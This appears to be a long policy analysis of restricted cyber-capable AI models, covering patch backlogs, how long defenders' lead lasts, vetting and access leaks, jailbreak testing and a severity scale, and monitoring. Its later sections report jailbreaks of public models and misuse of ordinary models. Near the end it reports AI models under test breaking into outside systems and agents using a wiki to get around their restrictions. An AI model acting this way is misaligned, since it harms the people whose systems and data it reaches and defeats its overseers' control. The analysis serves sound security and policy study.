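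VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) goes too far in its criticism when it compares 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, a repair rate of 0.6%. Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of those findings, so nobody could have fixed them in response. The 217 comes from Anthropic's detailed ledger, while its dashboard counts 629 patches. Garrity noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected that Anthropic had not reviewed the ledger carefully enough. By the dashboard's figures, maintainers have patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%, which is still low.

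### From a report to an installed repair

Suppose Claude reports that a malformed file can crash a widely used library. An outside firm has to reproduce the crash, judge how serious it is and check that nobody has already fixed it. The maintainers then decide whether the crash is a security problem given how people use the library. They write a fix, test that it breaks nothing else and publish a new version. Companies that build the library into their products then have to update those products, and their customers have to install the updates.

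Writing the fix is often the quick part of handling a vulnerability report. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), says that assessing a report takes hours or days, and that better reports take longer. Few reports come with a fix, and people who run the same tools often report the same flaw. Anthropic found that a flaw of high or critical severity takes two weeks to patch on average, yet by 22 May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. Many of those reports were recent, and Anthropic probably missed some unannounced patches, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Most open-source projects have very few people to do this work. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than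 90% of the code added in a year.

Models can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this, but someone has to check that the patches work. Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, interviews a co-author of a study in which about half of the AI-written patches failed.

Patching software takes people and carries its own risks. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration within about a week, and press reports linked them to rushed patches. A bad update can disrupt a hospital as much as a minor attack. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore want operators of critical infrastructure to patch the riskiest flaws first and protect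 systems in other ways when they can't patch them.

Slow repair can limit how much a head start improves security. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders find 400 serious flaws a week and fix 150. After 26 weeks they would have found 10,400 and fixed 3,900, leaving 6,500 known but unfixed. Doubling the head start at the same rates would double the number fixed, but it would also leave 13,000 unfixed. If defenders searched twice as fast for the original 26 weeks, 16,900 known flaws would remain unfixed. If they doubled the repair rate instead, 2,600 would remain.

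These 6,500 flaws were in the software before anyone searched for them, so finding them has not by itself made anyone less safe. The danger depends on how often attackers find the same ones. If attackers independently find 1% of them each month, they will have about 65 to exploit after the first month. Anyone who stole the defenders' list would get all 6,500 at once.

Anthropic's open-source programme repairs a smaller share of flaws than the hypothetical defenders do. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws, of which 97 were known to be patched, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). From then until November, reports rose by about 149 a week and known patches by about 23 a week, and the share patched doubled from 6% to 12%. Comparing patches with reports is somewhat unfair to maintainers, because 3,225 of the reports reached them without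 an outside check and may include false alarms.

Patch the Planet does better, with 23% of its reports fixed. Its researchers check reports and remove duplicates before maintainers see them, which probably helps. But the projects also volunteered for the programme, and many of the listed flaws are in one networking tool, Scapy.

Repair capacity is growing elsewhere too. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle because AI is finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs, Canonical Changes to a Two-Week Stable* (2026). Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly release in July. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said in November that he saw signs that the flood of patches had peaked. If he is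 right, maintainers may start to catch up.

### How a repair can help attackers

A published patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. An attacker compares the old version with the new one, works out from the changed lines what was wrong, and writes an exploit to use against people who have not updated. Skilled attackers did this by hand long before AI, but models make it faster, and the attacker may not need the best one. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and the restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%. The gap was wider on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, where GPT-5.5 scored 26% and GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%.

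In open-source projects, a public fix can reveal a flaw before it protects anyone. Maintainers often fix the main copy of the code first and add the fix to released versions later, or forget to. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses Nisimi's search for fixes that never reached a released version. These missing fixes used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find, presumably for attackers as well. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, that AI agents can build working exploits from public clues while the details are still supposed to be secret.

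The software industry usually publishes a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Anthropic plans a 30-day period for high and critical flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period pushes maintainers to act and gives attackers less time to find the flaw independently. But it also makes the details public while more people still run the old version, so it works well for a browser that updates itself and badly for a water utility that installs patches twice a year.

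### How long the lead lasts

A defender's lead ends when attackers can do the same work, which may be some time after a rival developer has an equally good model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on cybersecurity benchmarks within weeks of Anthropic's April announcement. But OpenAI released it with safeguards, so attackers did not automatically get the capabilities the partners had.

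The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview had a clearer lead on long attacks. According to Anthropic, it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before release, but OpenAI's account of that work includes no comparison with Mythos.

Models that attackers can run without supervision matter more than supervised ones. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite an estimate that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. If this holds for hacking, Chinese developers, many of whom publish their weights, would match the April version of Mythos between July and November 2026. Nathan Lambert estimates that open models trail by 6 to 18 months, which means they would match it between October 2026 and October 2027. Both estimates cover models in general, so the lag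 in writing exploits could be shorter or longer. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which Saxe considers a bigger emergency than Mythos, was available by mid-August.

In June, Anthropic forecast that many companies, not only OpenAI, would catch up in 6 to 12 months. That window runs from December 2026 to June 2027, so it's too soon to judge the forecast. On 14 November, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, still expected the worst in "just a few months" and thought there wouldn't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure.

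Some criminals were using AI to write exploits well before then. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believed attackers had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw that has no fix yet. The criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit shows that attackers had some of this ability within about a month of Glasswing's launch, though it doesn't show that they had anything as good as Mythos.

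The partners' lead in finding flaws probably lasted only weeks for many kinds of flaw. Their lead in writing exploits without supervision was probably at least three months and may not have ended yet. The usual period between discovering a flaw and publishing it is also about three months. A partner that found a flaw in its own product in April and updated its customers automatically could easily have finished in time, but a volunteer who received the report in June and whose users install updates by hand may well not have.

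Defenders also need a new lead each time AI models improve. The UK government estimates that AI cyber capabilities double every four months, twice as fast as before, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt. Even if defenders fix every flaw that Mythos Preview can find in a browser, a model from the following winter may find more. Defenders gain a lasting advantage only if serious flaws start to run out, or if developers catch new ones before they ship the code. Many Glasswing partners now check for flaws before release. Flaws removed at that stage need no report, patch or update, so these checks may eventually matter more than searching old code. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever, with a "critical window of risk" before that happens.

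### Recognising a flaw and finding one

How large the lead was depends partly on what cheaper models can do. The main evidence that they are capable is Aisle's experiment with small open-weight models. But Aisle gave the models the code that contained the flaws, and finding flaws there is much easier than searching a whole program for them.

Recognising a flaw in a function that researchers have already picked out is much easier than finding one in a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of which contain a serious flaw, and a small model flags 90% of flawed functions but also 5% of sound ones. If researchers show it only the five flawed functions, it will probably flag four or five and look excellent. If it has to check the whole program, it will produce the same four or five correct reports along with about 500 false ones, and somebody will have to spend hours or days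 on each. A fair test would therefore include the repaired version of each function, because a model that flags both versions has not identified the flaw.

Finding a flaw can also take more than checking functions one by one, because some flaws arise only when two distant parts of a program rely on different assumptions. The model then has to choose which parts to examine together. An exploit may then have to use several such flaws in the right order.

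Small models can still be useful to defenders, as Fort argues, and Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run. A good system can also test each report automatically, for example by trying to make the program crash, and discard those that fail. Aisle builds systems of this kind, which may be why its results are better than its models alone would suggest.

Cases where two teams find the same flaw are better evidence, because nobody tells the second team where to look. According to VulnCheck, Aisle found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic told the maintainers. The restricted model gave defenders no lead on these flaws, but these cases don't show how many of Anthropic's other findings everyone else would have missed.

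### Whether attacks have become rarer

The number of publicly disclosed software flaws has risen sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but only 442 of the 2026 flaws, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. The restricted model therefore accounts for few of the publicly disclosed flaws.

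Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. In the first half of 2026, attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, nearly the same number as in earlier periods, although many more flaws had become public. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. One of the exploited flaws, which Claude discovered in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, lets a stranger read a site's database.

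Google's figures are less comforting. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google counted 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-day cases rose more slowly, from 8 a month to 11. Google and VulnCheck must be using very different definitions, since VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, or more than 80 a month. VulnCheck's finding that attackers still use about 1.4% of flaws is only partly reassuring, because if that share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too.

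These figures don't show whether the head start worked, because without Glasswing attacks might have risen much more, or by the same amount. AI had also not yet changed most attacks much. Recorded Future (2026) found that in the first half of the year attackers mostly used AI to improve existing methods rather than to run fully autonomous operations.

### Why biology is different

Anthropic expects the same problem to arise with other capabilities that help both attackers and defenders. Biology is the obvious candidate, but the argument for a head start applies poorly there.

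A defender who finds a software flaw has found what an attacker would use, and one patch can protect every machine that installs it. A biologist who uses a model to discover how to make a virus more dangerous has not made anyone safer, because the weakness is in the human body and cannot be patched. Protection requires vaccines, drugs, tests and cleaner air, which people must develop, test, manufacture and persuade others to use. Covid-19 vaccines arrived unusually quickly, but about eleven months still passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisation of a vaccine that had completed a large trial. A lead of three to seven months would have been too short, even for a single virus that everyone was already working on.

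A list of findings is also more dangerous in biology than in software. A stolen list of software flaws loses most of its value as people install the fixes, but a list of ways to make viruses more harmful could stay dangerous for decades.

Attackers in biology are slower too. Even with a good protocol, they need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, whereas a hacker with a working exploit can attack thousands of computers the same afternoon. This gives defenders more time after a dangerous model spreads, but they still don't know which threat to prepare for. They would do better to use a head start to build defences that work against many diseases, such as faster vaccine manufacture and monitoring of sewage for new pathogens, although these take years to develop.

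In biology, the closest thing to a patch is an update to the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. If trusted researchers find a way to disguise a dangerous sequence, the companies can update their screening within weeks, so early access could help there much as it does in cybersecurity. For most of the rest of biology, the case for restricting a model has to depend on keeping misusers out, probably for as long as the capability remains dangerous.

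### What would settle the question

Partners could provide the most useful figures by recording, for each serious flaw, when they found it, when they fixed it, and when half and then 90% of their users had installed the fix. The totals, published without product names, would show how much of the head start the partners had used.

Glasswing's expansion in June also allows a rough comparison between its original fifty or so partners and the partners that joined that month. If early access protects software, attackers should exploit fewer old flaws in the original partners' products than in similar products from the newer partners. The groups differ in many ways, since Anthropic chose the largest technology firms first, so researchers would have to match products carefully and look at trends from before April.

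A controlled test could settle how much better the restricted model was. Researchers would give the same complete programs, budget and tools to Mythos, to a public model and to a small open-weight model, with no hints about where the flaws are. They would then count each model's confirmed flaws, false alarms and working exploits. The flaws would have to be unpublished when the models were trained, because otherwise a model might remember the answer.

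Anthropic's ledger may already hold some of the data on how quickly others catch up. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint (a "commitment hash") that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check that the details match once Anthropic publishes them. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. As the details come out, researchers could count how many of the flaws others had found in the meantime, and how long it took them. If outsiders independently find 20% within three months, the head start is short and repairs are urgent, but if they find 1%, most of the backlog could wait for an overworked maintainer without much danger.

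## Can vetting, routing and monitoring keep misusers out?

A head start is worth little if attackers can get into the restricted model too. In biology, where nobody can patch the weakness, keeping them out is most of the protection there is. Control can fail in five ways:

- An approved user turns bad.
- A thief takes over an approved account.
- A supplier leaks access.
- Someone gets past the safeguards on a public model.
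- An attacker assembles something harmful from requests that each look harmless.

Most of these had happened to at least one leading developer by December 2026. The worst known damage came from people using models that anyone could buy. That could mean the controls on restricted models work, or that few serious attackers have tried to get past them yet.

### Approved users and stolen accounts

Vetting shows a developer what applicants have done, which is a weak guide to what they will do with a powerful model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it. One attacker claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken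 into and extorted. If that is true, the attacker had much the same record that helps an honest security tester get approved.

An approved user who starts misusing their access is also hard to spot. For example, penetration testers routinely ask for exploits, so a tester's request for one to use against a former employer would not stand out.

Stolen access is better documented. In the ShinyHunters cases, attackers took a victim's API keys from the victim's software suppliers. Over about three weeks, they used one of the keys to break into a French retail chain and probe another company's systems, all on the victim's account. A key to Mythos would be worth much more to a thief than this one, which gave access to ordinary Claude models.

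Anthropic's rule that verified security teams replace their API keys at least every seven days would have cut those three weeks to one at most. The rule helps less if the thief is still inside the system that stores the keys, because he can collect each new one as it arrives. Login rules that require a physical security key stop someone who has tricked an employee out of a password, but not an intruder who has copied an API key from a program. Anthropic therefore needs both rules, and its ban on long-lived keys, which starts on 15 December, is probably worth the trouble it will cause customers.

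### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter, that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the source said the group was not using the model for cybersecurity.

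One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group combined that person's access with a guess about where the model was hosted. The guess drew on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. Weaknesses at two companies therefore contributed to the leak, and neither company was a Glasswing partner using the model to fix software.

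Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The statement's wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the problem from a journalist, though it may have known earlier and kept quiet. The unauthorized users reportedly still had access when the story came out, so if Anthropic's monitoring had flagged them, nobody had acted on it.

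Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation, so it is unclear what the company changed. The login, device and seat rules in its October verification programme would make some leaks of this kind harder, but they apply to customers, and the weak point in April was one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

The damage was probably small, because the people who got in seem to have been more curious than malicious. But David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and a leak through one contractor does not show that anyone else got in the same way. Still, a state intelligence service has more patience and money than a group of hobbyists, and would not have shown a reporter what it was doing.

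The April leak seems to be the only well-documented case of outsiders reaching a restricted cyber model, but unauthorised access to ordinary models is common. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) describes a network of resellers who illegally sell access to top American models in China. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports on an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about thirty tenants sold access to Claude. Resellers would find it harder to get access to Mythos, since Anthropic gives it to named organisations instead of anyone with a payment card. But the trade shows that there are buyers, and that a rule about where customers live is easy to get around.

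### Fifty partners and two hundred

Lindner thought a leak was bound to happen. Thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, and in his view each new partner made a leak more likely.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of partners. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has an independent 1% chance of leaking access in a given year. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200 partners, roughly the number in Glasswing after June, it is about 87%.

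| Partners | Yearly risk per partner | At least one leak in six months | At least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 22% | 39% |
| 200 | 1% | 63% | 87% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 10% | 18% |

In this example, if better logins and managed devices cut each partner's risk tenfold, a developer could expand its list from 50 partners to 200 and still halve the chance of a leak. This is a good reason to strengthen security requirements as well as keep the list short, although nobody has published figures on how much such requirements reduce the risk.

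In practice, partners' risks are unequal and linked, because partners differ greatly in size and many use the same suppliers. One failure could expose several partners at once, which would make leaks rarer than in the example but larger. The April leak could have happened even if Glasswing had had no partners, because it came through an Anthropic contractor.

A developer can at least cut off leaked access once it discovers the leak, whereas it could not cut off someone who had stolen the model's weights. The length of a leak therefore matters about as much as its likelihood, because someone who already knows what they want to attack can do a lot in two weeks.

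### How testers attacked the public models

Someone who can't get access to Mythos can try to make its public counterpart, Fable, behave like it. Anthropic says Fable 5's cyber classifiers sort requests into four groups. They should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotaging a water plant, because these help attackers far more than defenders. They should also block high-risk dual-use work, including penetration testing and writing exploits, until Anthropic has better ways to limit it to people it trusts. They block many low-risk dual-use requests as part of the safety margin, and they should allow benign work such as debugging and installing patches.

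The results below come from Anthropic's accounts of the tests on Fable 5 and OpenAI's account of its own models.

| Who tested | What they tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hunters in a bug bounty run by Anthropic | Over 1,000 hours of attempts on Fable 5's classifiers | No universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Long tasks on Fable 5, in a brief first round | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
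| Other outside organisations that Anthropic engaged | Long tasks on Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak |
| An unnamed partner of Anthropic | Single harmful requests to Fable 5, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks | Fable 5 complied with none |
| Anthropic, using an automated attacker | Short and mostly simple hacking tasks on Fable 5, across 400 turns | More resistant than earlier public models |
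| CAISI, for the US government | Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June shutdown | Both extraordinarily strong |
| OpenAI | Its own set of cyber jailbreaks | Astra refused 91.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 59% |

A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is only limited evidence that the safeguards are strong. If bounty hunters needed 333 hours on average to find one, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000. A thousand attackers working separately would put in 333 hours in 20 minutes, although most would be less skilled than a bounty hunter. Testing went beyond the bounty, and Anthropic says that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

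The British result is the most worrying in the table. The institute's specialist testers made progress in a short time, which suggests that skill matters more than hours spent. Anthropic reported that nobody had completed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June, but wrote that someone probably would eventually. The company aims to make such a jailbreak so slow and expensive that it can notice and stop attackers before they succeed.

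The partner's test used single requests and published jailbreaks, which are the easiest kind of attack to stop because a developer can train its classifiers to recognise them. A patient attacker would work over many turns and try new methods. Anthropic's automated attacker did work over many turns, and could go back and start again when the safeguards blocked it, but some of its tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of its live system on more complex and realistic tasks, which suggests that the attacker sometimes succeeded on the simple ones.

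Most of these tests also looked for universal jailbreaks, but an attacker may not need one. Anthropic concedes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. Someone who wants to break into one company needs help with a few steps, and may be able to do the rest alone or with another model.

OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse. OpenAI had strengthened Sol's defences against universal jailbreaks that its automated testers had found, but someone still found a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers,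 so he has an interest in more testing, but he also has more experience of it than most.

Astra's 91.5% is a clear improvement on Sol, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, points out that Astra still complied with the other 8.5% of requests. The figure seems to measure the model's own refusals, and in normal use an attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and monitoring. It cannot be compared with the partner's result for Fable 5, because the two tests used different attacks and OpenAI wrote its own. OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks against new models to check that its fixes still hold, which protects against known attacks but reveals little about new ones.

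Later Anthropic models have had less outside testing in at least one respect. According to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026), the Financial Times revealed in September that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. The testers who had made the most progress against Fable 5 therefore had no early access to the next Mythos model. A day after the FT's story, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agreement may bring more outside scrutiny, but METR lacks a government's intelligence about attackers.

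### Grading a jailbreak

In June, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much one jailbreak mattered, and they had no common measure to settle it. In July Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
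- **Breadth:** for how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn of it?

The sum of the scores determines the jailbreak's severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the developer may raise the level, for instance because there is no quick fix, but may not lower it.

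Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. By this reasoning, the Amazon researchers' jailbreak would probably also be CJS-0, because weaker models could match its results.

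The scale is a sensible way to measure what an attacker has gained. Officials reportedly feared in June that worse jailbreaks were about to follow, and the scale doesn't deal very well with that concern because it mainly scores what a technique has already produced. A developer can raise the level when a jailbreak combines dangerously with other known ones, but that leaves the hardest judgement to the company whose product is at stake.

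Adding the scores can also rank a minor jailbreak above a powerful one. If all four questions are scored from 0 to 4, as the first is, a secret jailbreak that greatly speeds up experts on every kind of attack, but is very hard to discover and use, could score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. A well-known trick that helps slightly with a couple of tasks could score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. This ranking makes some sense, because attackers already have the trick and may never find the secret jailbreak. But most people would want the developer to fix the secret one first, and the draft leaves that to the developer's discretion.

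The scale still appears to be a draft, and no developer seems to have announced that it has formally adopted it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported it in August and called on other companies to join the work. OpenAI wrote in September that it was working with industry partners on a common jailbreak rating system, but did not say whether it meant this scale.

A shared severity scale would matter most for jailbreaks that outsiders report, because developers now grade these themselves, often by private rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that self-grading tempts developers to understate severity, because a successful universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Some reports get no grade. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

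Anthropic and OpenAI pay for reports of biological and chemical jailbreaks, but only from people they accept, who must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding, tell other affected companies and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearing house to take in reports, grade them consistently and warn every affected developer at once. That seems much better than the present arrangement, mostly because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

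### Harm in harmless pieces

A developer has to look across conversations to catch a plan that an attacker has split into harmless-looking requests. Anthropic uses its stored records for this, and OpenAI has tried to make Astra's safeguards use information from earlier conversations. Both measures work best when the attacker uses one account.

The largest known example of spreading requests out was commercial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on its answers. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might look normal for a busy programmer. Anthropic could detect the campaigns only by linking accounts to one another, and by the time it did, the developers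 had presumably got much of the training data they wanted.

An attacker who plans a break-in needs far fewer requests than that, so there is less of a pattern to find. He can also divide the work between developers, so that no single one has the records to recognise it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others can share information about jailbreaks. Sharing what individual customers asked would be much more useful for detecting divided work, but it would seriously intrude on the privacy of everyone else.

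Verification helps with this problem more than classifiers do, because opening 24,000 accounts would be very hard if each needed a passport and a live selfie instead of just an email address and a way to pay.

### Which models misusers used

The misusers described in Anthropic's September report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the models that ordinary customers buy. The company found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos apart from one case of distillation. The report covers seven kinds of harm, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

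Attackers have carried out serious attacks with ordinary models. One group, whose activity matches public reports about the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used Claude at every stage, and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product started detecting it. In another case, ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Anthropic says that a hacktivist, various criminals and a state operator each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

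Anthropic also thinks people worry too much about AI writing exploits and too little about AI speeding up the other steps of an attack. That view is awkward for partner programmes, because their main purpose is to keep exploit-writing skill away from attackers. If most of the danger lies in the other steps, restricting Mythos does little to reduce it, and the safeguards on ordinary models matter more than people usually recognise.

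The absence of Fable and Mythos from the report's cases supports only limited conclusions. Fable was on sale for only about nine weeks of the period, and Mythos had few users. The report also describes only the most notable of the cases Anthropic noticed, and an attacker who had found a reliable way around Fable's classifiers would be among the hardest to notice. Still, Fable was Anthropic's best public model, so criminals who cared about quality had good reason to try it. Their use of Opus and Haiku instead is some evidence that the classifiers made Fable a poor choice for them, or that they did not need anything better.

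### Records, revocation and the customer's own servers

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule also covers traffic that reaches its Mythos-class models through other companies' cloud services. The company promised to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, to log every time an employee looked at it, and not to train models on it. The records let investigators review an account's earlier requests after one looks suspicious. When someone reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic can also search the past month's records to see who else has used it.

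Keeping records for 30 days would just have covered the three weeks of attacks made with a stolen key. If an espionage group prepared for half a year, only its last month would be on record. Longer retention would capture more of such a group's activity, but it would also give a thief more to steal from Anthropic, and some customers already find 30 days too long.

Anthropic is preparing to run its automated checks inside those customers' infrastructure, under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. This could be better than the present exception for security customers with zero data retention, which leaves nobody outside the customer's organisation with records to examine afterwards. Its value depends on details that Anthropic has not yet explained. An intruder who controls the customer's network, or a dishonest administrator, might be able to alter or delete the records before the checks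 run. Anthropic's investigators would also need some way to request the text that triggered an alarm.

Monitoring is only useful if someone acts on it, and developers can respond in steps. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and it examines more of those users' activity at a time. This is gentler than closing an account and suits cases where the evidence is weak. Anthropic says it will start deploying fixes for the worst jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and that it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI has a similar team.

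Revoking access is quick, as the June shutdown showed. Finding out that someone should be cut off takes longer, as the two weeks of the April leak showed. Revocation also can't take back the exploits or lists of flaws that a user already has.

### When nobody is misusing the model

All these controls govern people and do little about what a model does by itself. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not know for a week that two models it was testing had attacked Hugging Face in July. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Anthropic has found four cases in which Claude models under test got into other organisations' systems. In the fourth, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own practice target and tried repeatedly to give up, but a fault in the test set-up prevented it from stopping. It then found an outside machine, which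 it said it believed was part of the exercise, gained administrator access and read someone's personal information. Muncaster reports that Anthropic missed this case in its first search, of 141,000 test transcripts, and found no others in a wider search of 481 million. Also in September, researchers reported that AI agents had made about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki, using it to swap answers and get around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. Identity checks and seat limits would have made no difference to any of this. Isolating the test systems or monitoring the models' actions might have helped, and OpenAI added both after the July attack.

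## What restrictions cost legitimate users and who is left out

Controls strict enough to stop an attacker also stop some legitimate users. A programmer may be switched to a weaker model while fixing code, and a security team in Poland may wait weeks for a model that a similar team in Ohio already uses. These effects should be easier to measure than misuse, because the people affected are customers, who complain. But developers have published few figures, and most of those are percentage changes without a starting rate.

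### How often Fable stops harmless work

The longest series of figures is for Fable, the public version of Mythos. All of them come from Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on users | What Fable still would not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on sale | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions | Almost any biology, all dual-use cyber work |
| 1 July | Stricter cyber classifier | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging | The same |
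| 7 August | Rewritten biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology, molecular design, dual-use cyber work |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with a revised cyber classifier | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code | Exploits, break-in tests, scans of compiled programs, professional life science |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic admitted the new classifier in the July change would flag harmless requests more often, but gives no figure for the increase.

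Later figures give a rough upper limit on how much the July change increased false alarms. If Anthropic measured September's 60% cut against the July classifier, users were left with 40% of July's interventions. Anthropic also wrote in its system card that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch. For both to be true, the July change must have raised the rate to less than 2.5 times its launch level, because 40% of 2.5 is 1.

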